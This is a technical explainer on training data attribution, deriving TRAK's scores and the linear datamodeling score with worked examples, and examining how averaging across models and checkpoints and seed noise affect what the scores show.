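# TRAK data attribution: combining scores across checkpoints, and what the total can hide

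## What an attribution score claims and how it is tested

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a chosen output of a machine-learning model. Engineers use it to trace a wrong prediction back to bad data, find mislabelled or poisoned examples, and decide which data to keep. An attribution method gives each training example a single numerical score. TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023), computes its scores by averaging over several trained models. TracIn, a 2020 method by Garima Pruthi and colleagues, instead adds up scores along a training run.

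Both methods are based on how a neural network is trained. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. A *loss* measures how badly the current parameters do on one example. In classification, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, so the loss is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The *gradient* of the loss has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent takes a small batch of examples, moves each parameter slightly in the direction opposite to its gradient entry, and repeats this thousands of times.

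A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in a training run. The *random seed* determines the arbitrary choices in a run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models, which often behave noticeably differently. The *query* is the test example or output under study.

### The question behind a score

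A score answers a counterfactual question: how would this output change if the training data were different? The simplest change is to delete one example. Write $S$ for the training set, $\theta(S)$ for the parameters that training on it produces, and $f(q;\theta)$ for the model's output on query $q$. The *leave-one-out influence* of example $z_i$ is then

$$f(q;\theta(S)) - f(q;\theta(S\setminus z_i)).$$

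Measuring this directly takes one retraining per example, and in practice far more, because the effect of a single example is small compared with the differences between seeds. A leave-one-out test in *LoRIF* (2026) removed 50 examples, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 text sequences and repeated everything over 50 seeds, which took 2,550 training runs of a small language model.

The *influence function* replaces deletion with a nudge. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took it over from robust statistics. Give $z_i$ a slight extra weight $\epsilon$ in the average training loss, and ask how fast the query's output responds:

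$$\frac{d f(q;\hat\theta)}{d\epsilon} = -\,\nabla_\theta f(q;\hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i;\hat\theta).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained parameters. The last factor is the gradient of the loss on $z_i$, and the minus sign reverses it to give the direction that improves the fit to $z_i$. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the parameter shift in directions where the loss curves sharply and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat. The first factor, the gradient of the query's output, converts the parameter shift into a change in output. Deleting $z_i$ from $n$ examples corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted effect of deletion is the influence times $-1/n$.

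A model with one parameter shows how good the approximation is. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, the loss on $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, and the output is $\theta$. Training gives the mean, $\theta=3$. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient of the loss on the example 6 is $3-6=-3$, so the influence of that example is $+3$. The formula predicts that deleting it moves the output by $-3/4$, to 2.25. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2. The predicted change has the right sign but is too small, and this error shrinks as the training set grows.

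The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss and that the loss is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum. Koh and Liang found that its predictions closely matched actual retraining for logistic regression on handwritten digits. Deep networks violate the convexity assumption, and their training often stops before reaching a minimum. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid both assumptions by differentiating through every step of training, which gives the exact response to a small change in a training example's weight.

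### Which sign means help

Sign conventions differ between methods. TRAK's output is the correct-class margin, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. A positive TRAK score means that the training example raises this margin. A positive TracIn score means that training on the example lowers the query's loss, which also helps because the loss falls whenever the margin rises. Bayesian influence, a related measure, estimates how extra weight on a training example changes the query's average loss over many parameter settings near the trained one. A negative Bayesian influence value therefore means that the example helps. A negative value from the formula above also means this if the output $f$ is the query's loss.

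In the TRAK paper, Park and colleagues print the influence function without its leading minus sign. Taken literally, that formula gives the effect of reducing the example's weight. TRAK's scores are unaffected because the paper derives them separately from a leave-one-out formula for logistic regression.

### The linear datamodeling score

Testing attribution scores requires changing the training data and retraining the model. The standard test grew out of *datamodels*, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced in *Datamodels* (2022). A datamodel is a function that predicts a model's output on a query, given only which examples were in the training set. A linear datamodel gives each example a fixed weight and adds up the weights of those present. Fitting one directly requires training many models. Park and colleagues used up to 300,000 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training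 images.

The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) measures how well the scores from a method that needs less compute can serve as those weights. The TRAK paper computes it as follows.

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training set, each half its size.
2. Train five models on each subset, 500 in all.
3. For one query, average the outputs of the five models that share a subset.
4. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples it contains.
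5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the 100 sums and the 100 averaged outputs. Spearman correlation compares rank orders: 1 means the same order, 0 no relation, and −1 the reverse order.
6. Repeat for 2,000 queries and take the mean.

A toy version has four training examples, A, B, C and D, with scores of +2, +1, −1 and +0.5 for some query, and three subsets of two examples each.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Averaged margin | Predicted rank | Observed rank |
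|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2 | 3 |
| C, D | −0.5 | 1.1 | 3 | 2 |

The rank differences are 0, −1 and 1, and their squares add up to 2. With $m$ subsets and no ties, Spearman's formula is $1 - 6\sum d^2/(m(m^2-1))$, which here gives $1-12/24 = 0.5$.

The LDS depends only on the order of the subset sums, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change it either, because each subset holds two examples and every sum rises by 10. But example C, which looked harmful at −1, now scores +4. An LDS computed on subsets of equal size therefore tests how examples compare with one another, but not whether the zero point is right. This may matter little in practice. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, computed exact influence scores for two models and found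 that each query's scores averaged close to zero over the training set. Still, a good LDS is weak evidence that any particular example's sign is correct.

### Seed noise

The averaged margins in the table could easily have come out in a different order. Suppose the five models trained on A and C had margins of 0.2, 1.6, 0.7, 1.3 and 0.7, and the five trained on C and D had margins of 1.5, 0.6, 1.2, 1.4 and 0.8. Someone who trained only the second model in each group would have measured margins of 1.6 and 0.6 and reported a perfect LDS of 1.

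No score can predict such differences, since the data are the same in all five runs. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat f - f)^2] = (\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

The first part depends on the attribution method. The second is the variance between seeds, and it stays the same whatever the scores are.

How much this costs on the LDS is now fairly well known. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, define $\lambda$ as the variance between seeds divided by the variance that the choice of subset causes. With $R$ models per subset, the correlation that an evaluator measures is, on the ordinary (Pearson) scale,

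$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

where $\rho$ is the value without retraining noise. For the typical query they estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for a small language model on WikiText-2, and 0.19 for a text classifier on the question-answering set QNLI. With five models per subset, then, flawless scores would reach only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10, against 0.96 and 0.98 on the other two. With one model per subset the CIFAR-10 ceiling would drop to about 0.48. Raw LDS values from different datasets are not comparable without some allowance for this. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and subtract it.

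Attribution scores are also noisy because they come from trained models. The same formula applies, with the number of averaged attribution models in place of $R$. TRAK's averaging reduces this noise.

Noise affects leave-one-out tests more than it affects the LDS. In the benchmark that Deng, Li and colleagues built for *dattri* (2024), a software library for attribution, every method tested predicted leave-one-out effects in neural networks about as well as random guessing. TRAK did much better than random on the LDS with the same class of models, probably because deleting half the data changes the output far more than deleting one example, which makes the effect easier to distinguish from noise.

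Because the standard LDS averages over seeds, it tests predictions of what a new model, trained from scratch on other data, would do on average. Someone investigating a deployed model may instead want to know how an example affected that particular model. To measure this, Ilyas and Engstrom hold the seed fixed during retraining, which removes the second part of the error altogether. Averaging can also hide an example's effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the outcome of training as a distribution over runs and identifies examples that change the distribution drastically without necessarily moving its mean. *f-INE* (2025) similarly defines influence by how easily one can tell runs with the example from runs without it.

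### The assumption that effects add up

Step 4 of the procedure treats the effect of a group as the sum of its members' effects. Park and colleagues chose this rule because nearly all attribution methods already imply it. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) explains that the rule follows mathematically for influence functions, since a group's predicted influence on a test loss is exactly the sum of its members' predicted influences. The true effect can differ from this sum. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves that the average effect of deleting a group equals the sum of individual influences plus a residual.

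Duplicates are the clearest source of a residual. Deleting one of two identical examples changes the output little because the other remains, but deleting both may change it a lot. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that, for linear regression, the ratio of the joint effect of such copies to the sum of their separate effects has no upper limit. The sum can also overstate the joint effect, since two examples may each have a positive effect but together have less effect than one of them alone.

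*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where the LDS is undefined even though the scores are, by a standard definition of fair credit, exactly right. The training data has four groups, and the model succeeds only if it was trained on group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, each group gets the same score, 1/4. The predicted output for every pair of groups is then 1/2, although four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. The LDS is undefined because a constant prediction has no rank order. Real retraining showed a milder form of the same loss. On an eight-group reasoning task with strong interactions built in, one of the paper's fitted predictors reached a rank correlation of 0.74 when it predicted each subset directly, but only 0.39 when it was reduced to one score per group and the scores were summed.

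That task was designed to be hard. Chen and colleagues tested exact influence scores on a more ordinary one, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and avoided seed noise by keeping the seed fixed. The LDS was 0.91 when they removed 1% of the data and 0.78 when they removed 5%. The shortfall from 1 must come from interactions between examples, or from the effect of deleting an example not being proportional to the effect of slightly changing its weight. For a language model fine-tuned on short stories, the LDS was above 0.99 at both sizes. Additivity thus seems to be a good approximation for small changes and some kinds of training, and a worse one elsewhere, and the TRAK protocol makes a much larger change by removing 50% of the data.

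### What the test leaves out about time

The LDS uses only fully trained models, each trained from start to finish without some of the examples. Suppose one training example lowers the query's loss by 3 units early in training and raises it by 3 units later, while another never has any effect. If nothing else intervenes, removing either one leaves the final output unchanged. Scores of zero for both would pass the test perfectly, so we cannot tell from a high LDS when an example mattered, or whether it had opposite effects at different times.

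Retraining can supply part of the missing history if someone measures the models during training. Heidari and colleagues did this for a small arithmetic task with eight groups of training data. They trained models on all 256 combinations of the groups, with three seeds each, and measured accuracy every two passes through the data. For the longest sums, training data with somewhat shorter sums contributed most early on, and data of the matching length contributed most later. Each contribution compares training with and without a group up to that checkpoint, so it shows the group's cumulative effect and does not isolate its effect at any single step.

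## How TRAK scores a training example from one model

TRAK starts from a finished model and needs no record of the training run. It replaces the network with a logistic regression that approximates it near the trained parameters. It then applies a formula that Daryl Pregibon published in 1981 for the effect of deleting one example from a logistic regression.

Logistic regression is a simple classifier that multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a number $f$, and turns $f$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-f})$. Its loss is convex, unlike a deep network's. Park and colleagues run TRAK on several models and average the results, using the same calculation for each.

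### The output function

TRAK attributes the correct-class margin, $f=\log(p/(1-p))$. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 has a margin of 0, and at 0.99 the margin is about 4.6. Solving for $p$ and substituting it into the usual classification loss gives

$$L = -\log p = \log\left(1+e^{-f}\right).$$

This is exactly the loss of a logistic regression with output $f$ in which every label is "yes". So a classifier with 1,000 classes becomes a single yes-or-no problem about whether the model gets the label right. Using a separate binary problem for each pair of classes would require about a million.

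The choice of $f$ also matters because the next step treats $f$ as linear in the parameters. Park and colleagues argue that using the loss itself as the output would linearise too much, since the loss is generally a highly nonlinear function of $f$. Without any linearisation, all the curvature would be left to the final Newton step, as in the ordinary influence function. The margin is a compromise between the two, and there was already evidence that linear datamodels predict it well.

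### Linearising the network

Near the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

$$f(z;\theta) \approx f(z;\hat\theta) + \nabla_\theta f(z;\hat\theta)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

If $f$ were $\theta^2$ and training had ended at $\theta=3$, the approximation would be $9+6(\theta-3)$. At 3.1 this gives 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. At 4 it gives 15 instead of 16.

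The approximate model is linear in the parameters, and its only input features for an image are the entries of that image's gradient. The dot product of two examples' gradients is the *tangent kernel*. It measures how much a small training step that raises the margin on one example also raises it on the other. TRAK computes this kernel after training, which is why its name includes "after kernel".

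This works well only if the gradient covers the whole network. When Park and colleagues used only the last layer's features, the LDS fell from 0.516 to 0.198 on CIFAR-2, a two-class subset of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 0.413 to 0.120, and on QNLI from 0.589 to 0.195. All six figures come from averages over 100 models.

In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) worked out the size of the error at each step of TRAK for models with fewer parameters than training examples. For these models, the linearisation error is of the same order as the influence itself. In their simulation of a three-class problem with 200 parameters, linearisation made typical influences 1.6 to 1.8 times too large. But it inflated strong and weak influences by similar factors, so the ranking stayed mostly the same.

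### Random projection

A network with 10 million parameters and 50,000 training examples has 500 billion gradient entries, about two terabytes at four bytes each. TRAK compresses each gradient to $k$ numbers:

$$\phi(z) = P^\top \nabla_\theta f(z;\hat\theta),$$

where $P$ is a random matrix with one row per parameter and $k$ columns, and its entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With $k=4{,}000$ the same data take up 0.8 gigabytes. Park and colleagues justify the step by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result that random projections approximately preserve the dot products within a fixed set of vectors. With this choice of $P$, every dot product also grows by a factor of about $k$, but that factor cancels in the final score.

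Libraries still offer this projection, though faster projections now exist. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a library for attributing the outputs of large language models, includes it alongside sparser random maps and a mask that keeps a random subset of the entries.

### The Newton step

Write $\phi_i$ for the projected gradient of training example $z_i$, $p_i$ for the probability the model gives its correct label, and $\Phi$ for the matrix whose rows are the $\phi_i$. Differentiating $\log(1+e^{-f})$ shows that each example pushes the parameters along $\phi_i$ with strength $1-p_i$. At the minimum of the training loss these pushes cancel:

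$$\sum_i (1-p_i)\,\phi_i = 0.$$

Deleting $z_i$ leaves an imbalance of $-(1-p_i)\phi_i$. Newton's method multiplies the imbalance by the inverse Hessian, moves the parameters by the result, and repeats to find the new minimum. Pregibon's approximation takes only the first step.

For logistic regression the Hessian is $\Phi^\top W\Phi$, where $W$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $p_i(1-p_i)$. The step needs the Hessian without the deleted example, but an algebraic identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives its inverse for every example from a single inversion. The predicted effect on the query $q$ is

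$$f(q;\theta(S)) - f(q;\theta(S\setminus z_i)) \approx \frac{\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top W\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i^\top(\Phi^\top W\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i.$$

The quantity $h_i$ is the *leverage* of the example, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the fit in the example's direction depends on that example alone. Leverage explains the error in the earlier calculation with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6. The influence function predicted that deleting the 6 would lower the mean by 0.75, but the mean fell by 1. Each number has a leverage of 1/4, and dividing 0.75 by 1 − 1/4 gives the actual change of 1.

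TRAK drops both $W$ and the denominator. Its score from one model is

$$\tau_i(q) = \underbrace{\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i}_{\text{kernel term}}\;\times\;\underbrace{(1-p_i)}_{\text{residual term}}.$$

The *kernel term* compares the projected gradients of the query and the training example, after adjusting for the gradients of all the other training data. The *residual term* is the probability the model gives to wrong labels on that training example. It is 0.01 if the model is 99% sure of the right answer, so examples the model has learned thoroughly get small scores. The TRAK software computes the residual term with a short formula, which avoids a second gradient computation.

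The TRAK score is close to the influence function, although it is derived differently. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* that $(1-p_i)\nabla f$ equals minus the gradient of the loss, and that, before projection, $\Phi^\top W\Phi$ divided by the number of examples is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. This matrix is a standard substitute for the Hessian that needs only first derivatives of the network and never has negative curvature.

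### A worked example

Suppose there are three training examples and $k=2$. The query's projected gradient is $(2,1)$.

| Example | $\phi_i$ | $p_i$ | Kernel term | Residual term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | (0, 2) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | (−1, −1) | 0.8 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The model is at a minimum, since $0.2(1,0)+0.1(0,2)+0.2(-1,-1)=(0,0)$. The kernel terms are computed in four steps.

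1. Add up products of gradient entries over the three examples. The first entries give $1+0+1=2$, the second entries give $0+4+1=5$, and the cross products give $0+0+1=1$. So $\Phi^\top\Phi=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&5\end{pmatrix}$.
2. Invert it. The determinant is $2\times5-1\times1=9$, and the inverse is $\tfrac19\begin{pmatrix}5&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$.
3. Multiply the inverse by the query's gradient. This gives $\tfrac19(10-1,\,-2+2)=(1,0)$.
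4. Take the dot product of $(1,0)$ with each training gradient, which gives 1, 0 and −1.

Multiplying by the residual terms gives scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.2. A raises the query's margin and C lowers it.

B scores zero even though its gradient has a dot product of 2 with the query's, the same as A's. Extra weight on B raises the second parameter, which would lower C's margin. The fit compensates by lowering the first parameter half as much, as shown by the product of the inverse matrix and B's gradient, $(-2/9,\,4/9)$. The query is twice as sensitive to the first parameter as to the second, so the two changes cancel.

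The three scores add up to zero. Scores from a single model at the minimum of its training loss do so for every query, because the pushes $(1-p_i)\phi_i$ add up to zero. This matches the near-zero averages that Chen and colleagues found for exact influence scores.

### What the simplifications drop

Restoring the diagonal weights shows what TRAK leaves out. The entries of $W$ are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.16, so

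$$\Phi^\top W\Phi=\begin{pmatrix}0.32&0.16\\0.16&0.52\end{pmatrix},$$

and its inverse times the query's gradient is $(6.25,\,0)$. The scores become 1.25, 0 and −1.25. The leverages are 0.59, 0.82 and 0.59, and dividing by one minus each gives 3.06, 0 and −3.06. The order is the same as before, but the numbers are 15 times larger. A TRAK score of 0.2 is therefore not a forecast that deleting the example will lower the margin by 0.2. The LDS cannot detect this because it ignores scale.

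For other queries the order changes too. If the query's projected gradient were $(1,1)$, TRAK would score A at 0.089 and B at 0.022, but the full Newton formula gives both 1.25. The difference is large because three examples share two dimensions. Leverages always add up to $k$, so the average here is 2/3. With 2,000 dimensions and 10,000 training images it would be 0.2, and the correction would matter less. (A training set this small is only good for showing the arithmetic. With one example gone, the model could fit the other two with unlimited confidence.)

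Park and colleagues measured the effect of each component on CIFAR-2, with $k=2{,}000$ and scores averaged over several models.

| Version of the score | LDS |
|---|---|
| TRAK as published | 0.499 |
| Leverage restored | 0.499 |
| Leverage and $W$ restored | 0.430 |
| $W$ restored | 0.403 |
| Residual term removed | 0.391 |
| Matrix $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ removed | 0.056 |

The inverse matrix matters most by far. Without it, the kernel term is a plain dot product of gradients, as in TracIn. The LDS is then 0.056, the same figure Park and colleagues report for TracIn on this dataset. In the worked example, multiplying the plain dot products by the residual terms would give scores of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6, and B would look helpful.

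The result for $W$ is harder to explain. Park and colleagues write in their main text that $W$ has little effect on the estimates, but restoring it in their ablation lowered the LDS by almost a tenth of a point. Logistic regression theory calls for $W$, so leaving it out should make the estimates worse. One possible reason it doesn't is that, after long training, a few examples with uncertain predictions dominate the matrix and make its inverse unstable. The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99.

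These LDS values depend heavily on averaging. A single model reached only 0.096 on CIFAR-2, even with $k=4{,}000$. The values also date from 2023, and they explain why the method took the form it did but don't show how it compares with current ones such as Ilyas and Engstrom's exact method. The older methods in the 2023 comparison may also have been less well tuned than they appeared. Wang and colleagues found that changing the regularisation of an influence-function method could triple its LDS.

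### Why a larger projection can lower accuracy

Park and colleagues found that the LDS on CIFAR-2 rose with $k$ at first but then fell, even though a larger $k$ preserves dot products better. The peak came at a larger $k$ when they averaged more models. They suspected that a small projection acts as *regularisation*, a restriction that stops a fit from depending too much on noise.

Wang and colleagues tested this by adding explicit regularisation. They added a constant $\gamma$ to each diagonal entry of the matrix before inverting it. With a large projection, such as 8,192 dimensions, TRAK did poorly when $\gamma$ was small. Once they tuned $\gamma$, larger projections gave a higher LDS than smaller ones. The original TRAK has no such constant, so its projection size also determined how strongly the matrix was regularised.

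The reason is the inversion. Suppose the matrix has eigenvalues 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which measure how much the training gradients vary in four directions. The inverse multiplies the query's gradient by 0.1 in the first direction and by 100 in the last, where the training data contain the least information. Adding $\gamma=0.1$ to each eigenvalue reduces the 100 to about 9 and barely changes the 0.1. A larger projection adds more of these weak directions. If $k$ exceeds the number of training examples, the matrix has no inverse.

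The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma doesn't cover this case, because it concerns dot products and not the inverse of a matrix built from them. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, worked out what projection needs instead. Without regularisation, it preserves every score only if $k$ is at least the rank of the matrix, which for a large network is roughly the number of training examples. Below that, no guarantee on the relative error is possible for all pairs of gradients. With regularisation, the required size depends on the *effective dimension*,

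$$d_\gamma = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\gamma},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues. In the example above it is $0.99+0.91+0.50+0.09\approx2.5$, although the rank is 4. Directions with eigenvalues far below $\gamma$ hardly count. In experiments with 5,000 training examples, a projection 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough to come close to the best achievable LDS.

Hu and colleagues also identify an error that affects new queries in particular. Part of a query's gradient may be perpendicular to every training gradient. That part doesn't affect the exact score, but random projection mixes it with the rest of the gradient and so adds a false contribution to the score, which shrinks as $k$ grows.

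Projecting to too few dimensions makes strong influences harder to distinguish from weak ones. Tong and colleagues show that projecting $d$ parameters to $k$ dimensions scales an example's influence on itself by roughly $k/d$, but its influence on an unrelated query by only about $\sqrt{k/d}$. At $k/d=1/100$, the strong influence shrinks a hundredfold and the weak one tenfold. In their 200-parameter simulation, the true ratio of the 5th percentile of self-influence to the 95th percentile of influence on unrelated queries was 1.66. It fell to 1.42 after projection to 150 dimensions, 0.89 at 50 and 0.42 at 20, so the two groups overlapped by 50 dimensions. The Newton step added almost no error.

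These findings are compatible with Park and colleagues' result. Tong and colleagues' theory assumes fewer parameters than examples and a well-behaved Hessian, and under those assumptions a larger $k$ can only help. Networks usually have far more parameters than examples, and then a larger $k$ helps only with suitable regularisation. In either case, TRAK scores separate strongly influential examples from irrelevant ones better than they rank examples of similar influence.

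### Gradients fixed at the end of training

Tuning the projection cannot remove TRAK's assumption about time. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the query's margin changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f(q;\theta_t)}{dt} = \sum_i \bigl(1-p_i(t)\bigr)\,\nabla f(z_i;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla f(q;\theta_t).$$

Both factors change with the parameters $\theta_t$ during training. To justify random projection, Park and colleagues replace the gradients at time $t$ with those of the final model. TRAK's score also uses the residual term from the end of training.

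Scoring from the final model alone loses nothing for a true logistic regression, because its features never change and its loss has a single minimum, so the final model doesn't depend on the route that training took. In a neural network, however, the gradients change during training, and the final model may depend on the route. Suppose that early in training an example has a residual of 0.9 and its gradient has a dot product of 3 with the query's. The example then raises the query's margin at a rate of 2.7. By the end of training, the residual is 0.01 and the dot product is 0. If $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is a multiple of the identity, TRAK gives this example a score of zero. That score is correct if later training erased the early effect, but wrong if the effect lasted, and we can't tell which happened from the final gradients alone.

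Park and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They cite earlier research suggesting that a network's features change quickly in the first stage of training, then stay nearly constant in a second stage, when training proceeds much as it would on a convex problem. TRAK models only the second stage. Park and colleagues suggest that the first may account for some of the remaining gap between TRAK's predictions and the outputs of retrained models, but they did not measure how much. Computing TRAK at an earlier checkpoint doesn't remove the assumption, because the calculation treats that checkpoint's gradients as fixed.

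## How TRAK combines models and checkpoints

In its standard form, TRAK averages over separately trained models, each of which saw a different random part of the training set. Park and colleagues also allow several checkpoints from one run as a substitute when training many models takes too much compute. People sometimes describe TRAK as adding up scores over the checkpoints of a training run, which is how TracIn works.

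### Why one model is not enough

Scores from one run partly reflect the accidents of that run. On CIFAR-2, TRAK's LDS is 0.096 with one model and 0.516 with 100.

The formula for retraining noise also gives a rough estimate of the noise in one model's scores. With $M$ attribution models, the LDS is about $\rho/\sqrt{1+\lambda/M}$, where $\lambda$ is now the variance of the noise in one model's predictions divided by the variance of the signal. Fitting the formula to the two CIFAR-2 figures gives $\lambda\approx39$ and $\rho\approx0.61$. For five models it then predicts 0.20, and Park and colleagues report 0.203. Some of that agreement must be luck, since the figures come from slightly different settings and the formula strictly applies to Pearson correlation. But it suggests that noise dominates a single model's scores and still outweighs the signal after averaging over five models.

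Training each model on a random subset has a different purpose, which is to handle duplicates. Suppose two training images are identical, and the query's margin is 2 units higher if the training set contains at least one of them. Both images then have leave-one-out scores of zero on the full set. In a random half of the data, each image's duplicate is missing about half the time. Adding the image raises the margin by 2 when its duplicate is missing, so its average effect over random halves is about 1.

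TRAK follows this reasoning only partly. The leave-one-out formula applies to examples the model was trained on, so strictly each model should contribute only to the scores of examples in its own subset. Park and colleagues used every model to score every example because the results were marginally better. The matrix in the kernel term also uses gradients from the whole training set, including examples outside the model's subset.

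TRAK scores computed from models trained on half the data might be predictive only when the LDS is also measured on models trained on half the data. Park and colleagues checked this by retraining on 75% of the data, and the scores remained predictive, though with lower correlations. Part of that drop came from using one model per subset in this test instead of five.

### Two averages, then a product

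For a given query and training example, let $r_m$ be the residual term and $a_m$ the kernel term from model $m$. That model's score is $r_m a_m$. The obvious way to combine $M$ models is to sum or average these scores. Both rank examples identically, since the mean is the sum divided by $M$.

TRAK does neither. It averages the two terms separately and multiplies the averages:

$$\tau = \bar r\,\bar a = \Bigl(\frac1M\sum_m r_m\Bigr)\Bigl(\frac1M\sum_m a_m\Bigr).$$

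To see how this differs from the mean score, write $r_m=\bar r+\delta_m$ and $a_m=\bar a+\varepsilon_m$. The deviations $\delta_m$ and $\varepsilon_m$ each add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish when we average the products:

$$\frac1M\sum_m r_m a_m = \bar r\,\bar a + \frac1M\sum_m\delta_m\varepsilon_m.$$

The last term is the covariance of the residual and kernel terms across models. TRAK's score is therefore the mean score minus this covariance.

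| Model | Residual term | Kernel term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.08 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |

Here TRAK gives $0.5\times0=0$, although the mean score is 0.24. The difference is the covariance between the residual and the kernel term across the three models. The kernel term is positive in the model with the largest residual and negative in the other two, but TRAK loses this pattern because it averages the two factors separately before multiplying them.

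The two rules can give scores with opposite signs. If the kernel terms were 0.8, −0.5 and −0.6, their mean would be −0.1 and TRAK's score would be −0.05, while the mean score would be about +0.14. A residual is one minus a probability, so it is never negative. The sign of a TRAK score therefore depends only on the mean kernel term, and the residuals affect only the score's size.

Another way to see the difference is to rewrite the mean score as

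$$\frac1M\sum_m r_m a_m = \bar r\cdot\frac{\sum_m r_m a_m}{\sum_m r_m}.$$

This is the average residual times a weighted average of the kernel terms, where models with larger residuals on the training example get more weight. TRAK instead weights every model's kernel term equally.

If the three rows of the table were successive checkpoints of one run, the weights would show how strongly the example moved the parameters at each one, because an example's effect on the parameters is proportional to its residual. The residual would fall from 0.9 to 0.1 as the model learned the example, so the example would have had the most effect when its gradient agreed with the query's, and very little by the time they disagreed. The mean score reflects this, but TRAK's score doesn't. For models trained from different seeds, the weights don't describe a change over time.

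On CIFAR-2, with $k=2{,}000$, TRAK's separate averages reached an LDS of 0.499, while averaging the scores themselves reached 0.416. Park and colleagues say they chose separate averages mainly for numerical stability. A more specific reason may be that the models train on different random subsets, so their residuals for the same image can differ greatly. Suppose models give an image's correct label a probability of 0.99 if they trained on it and 0.7 if they didn't. The residuals are then 0.01 and 0.3, so the models that didn't train on the image carry about 97% of the weight in the mean score. The other half of the ensemble contributes almost nothing, so less noise averages out.

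Tong and colleagues call the covariance a bias and prove that it generally doesn't vanish as the number of models grows, so the TRAK score approaches a fixed value that differs from the true mean of $r_m a_m$. They also show that the gap between strong and weak influences keeps the same order of magnitude despite the bias. On the CIFAR-2 test, the biased estimator predicted retraining better. But the LDS tests rankings, so this result is no reason to take the size of a combined score literally.

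A third option is to average before the matrix inversion. This means computing a table of dot products between all pairs of training gradients for each model, averaging the tables, and deriving one set of scores from the averaged table. Park and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-2, and the LDS fell to 0.120. They conclude that the network behaves more like an ensemble of kernel predictors than like one predictor with an averaged kernel.

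A more mundane explanation may be that combining models produces too many features for the number of training examples. Averaging the tables of $M$ models is equivalent, up to scale, to concatenating their $k$-dimensional projected gradients, which gives $Mk$ features per example. Ten models with 2,000 dimensions each would have 20,000 features for 10,000 training images. Inverting a matrix of that size without regularisation amplifies noise, as it does when a single model's projection is too large.

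### Checkpoints in place of models

Park and colleagues tested whether TRAK needs so many separate runs by fixing the total at 100 checkpoints on CIFAR-10 and varying how many runs these came from. They used the last checkpoints of each run and $k=4{,}000$.

| Separate runs | Checkpoints per run | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.329 |
| 6 | about 17 | 0.340 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.355 |

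Using five runs instead of 100 cuts training by 95% and lowers the LDS by about 7%. The extra checkpoints also help. In the paper's main results, 20 separate models with one checkpoint each reached an LDS of only 0.271 on CIFAR-10, though with a different projection size and an extra processing step.

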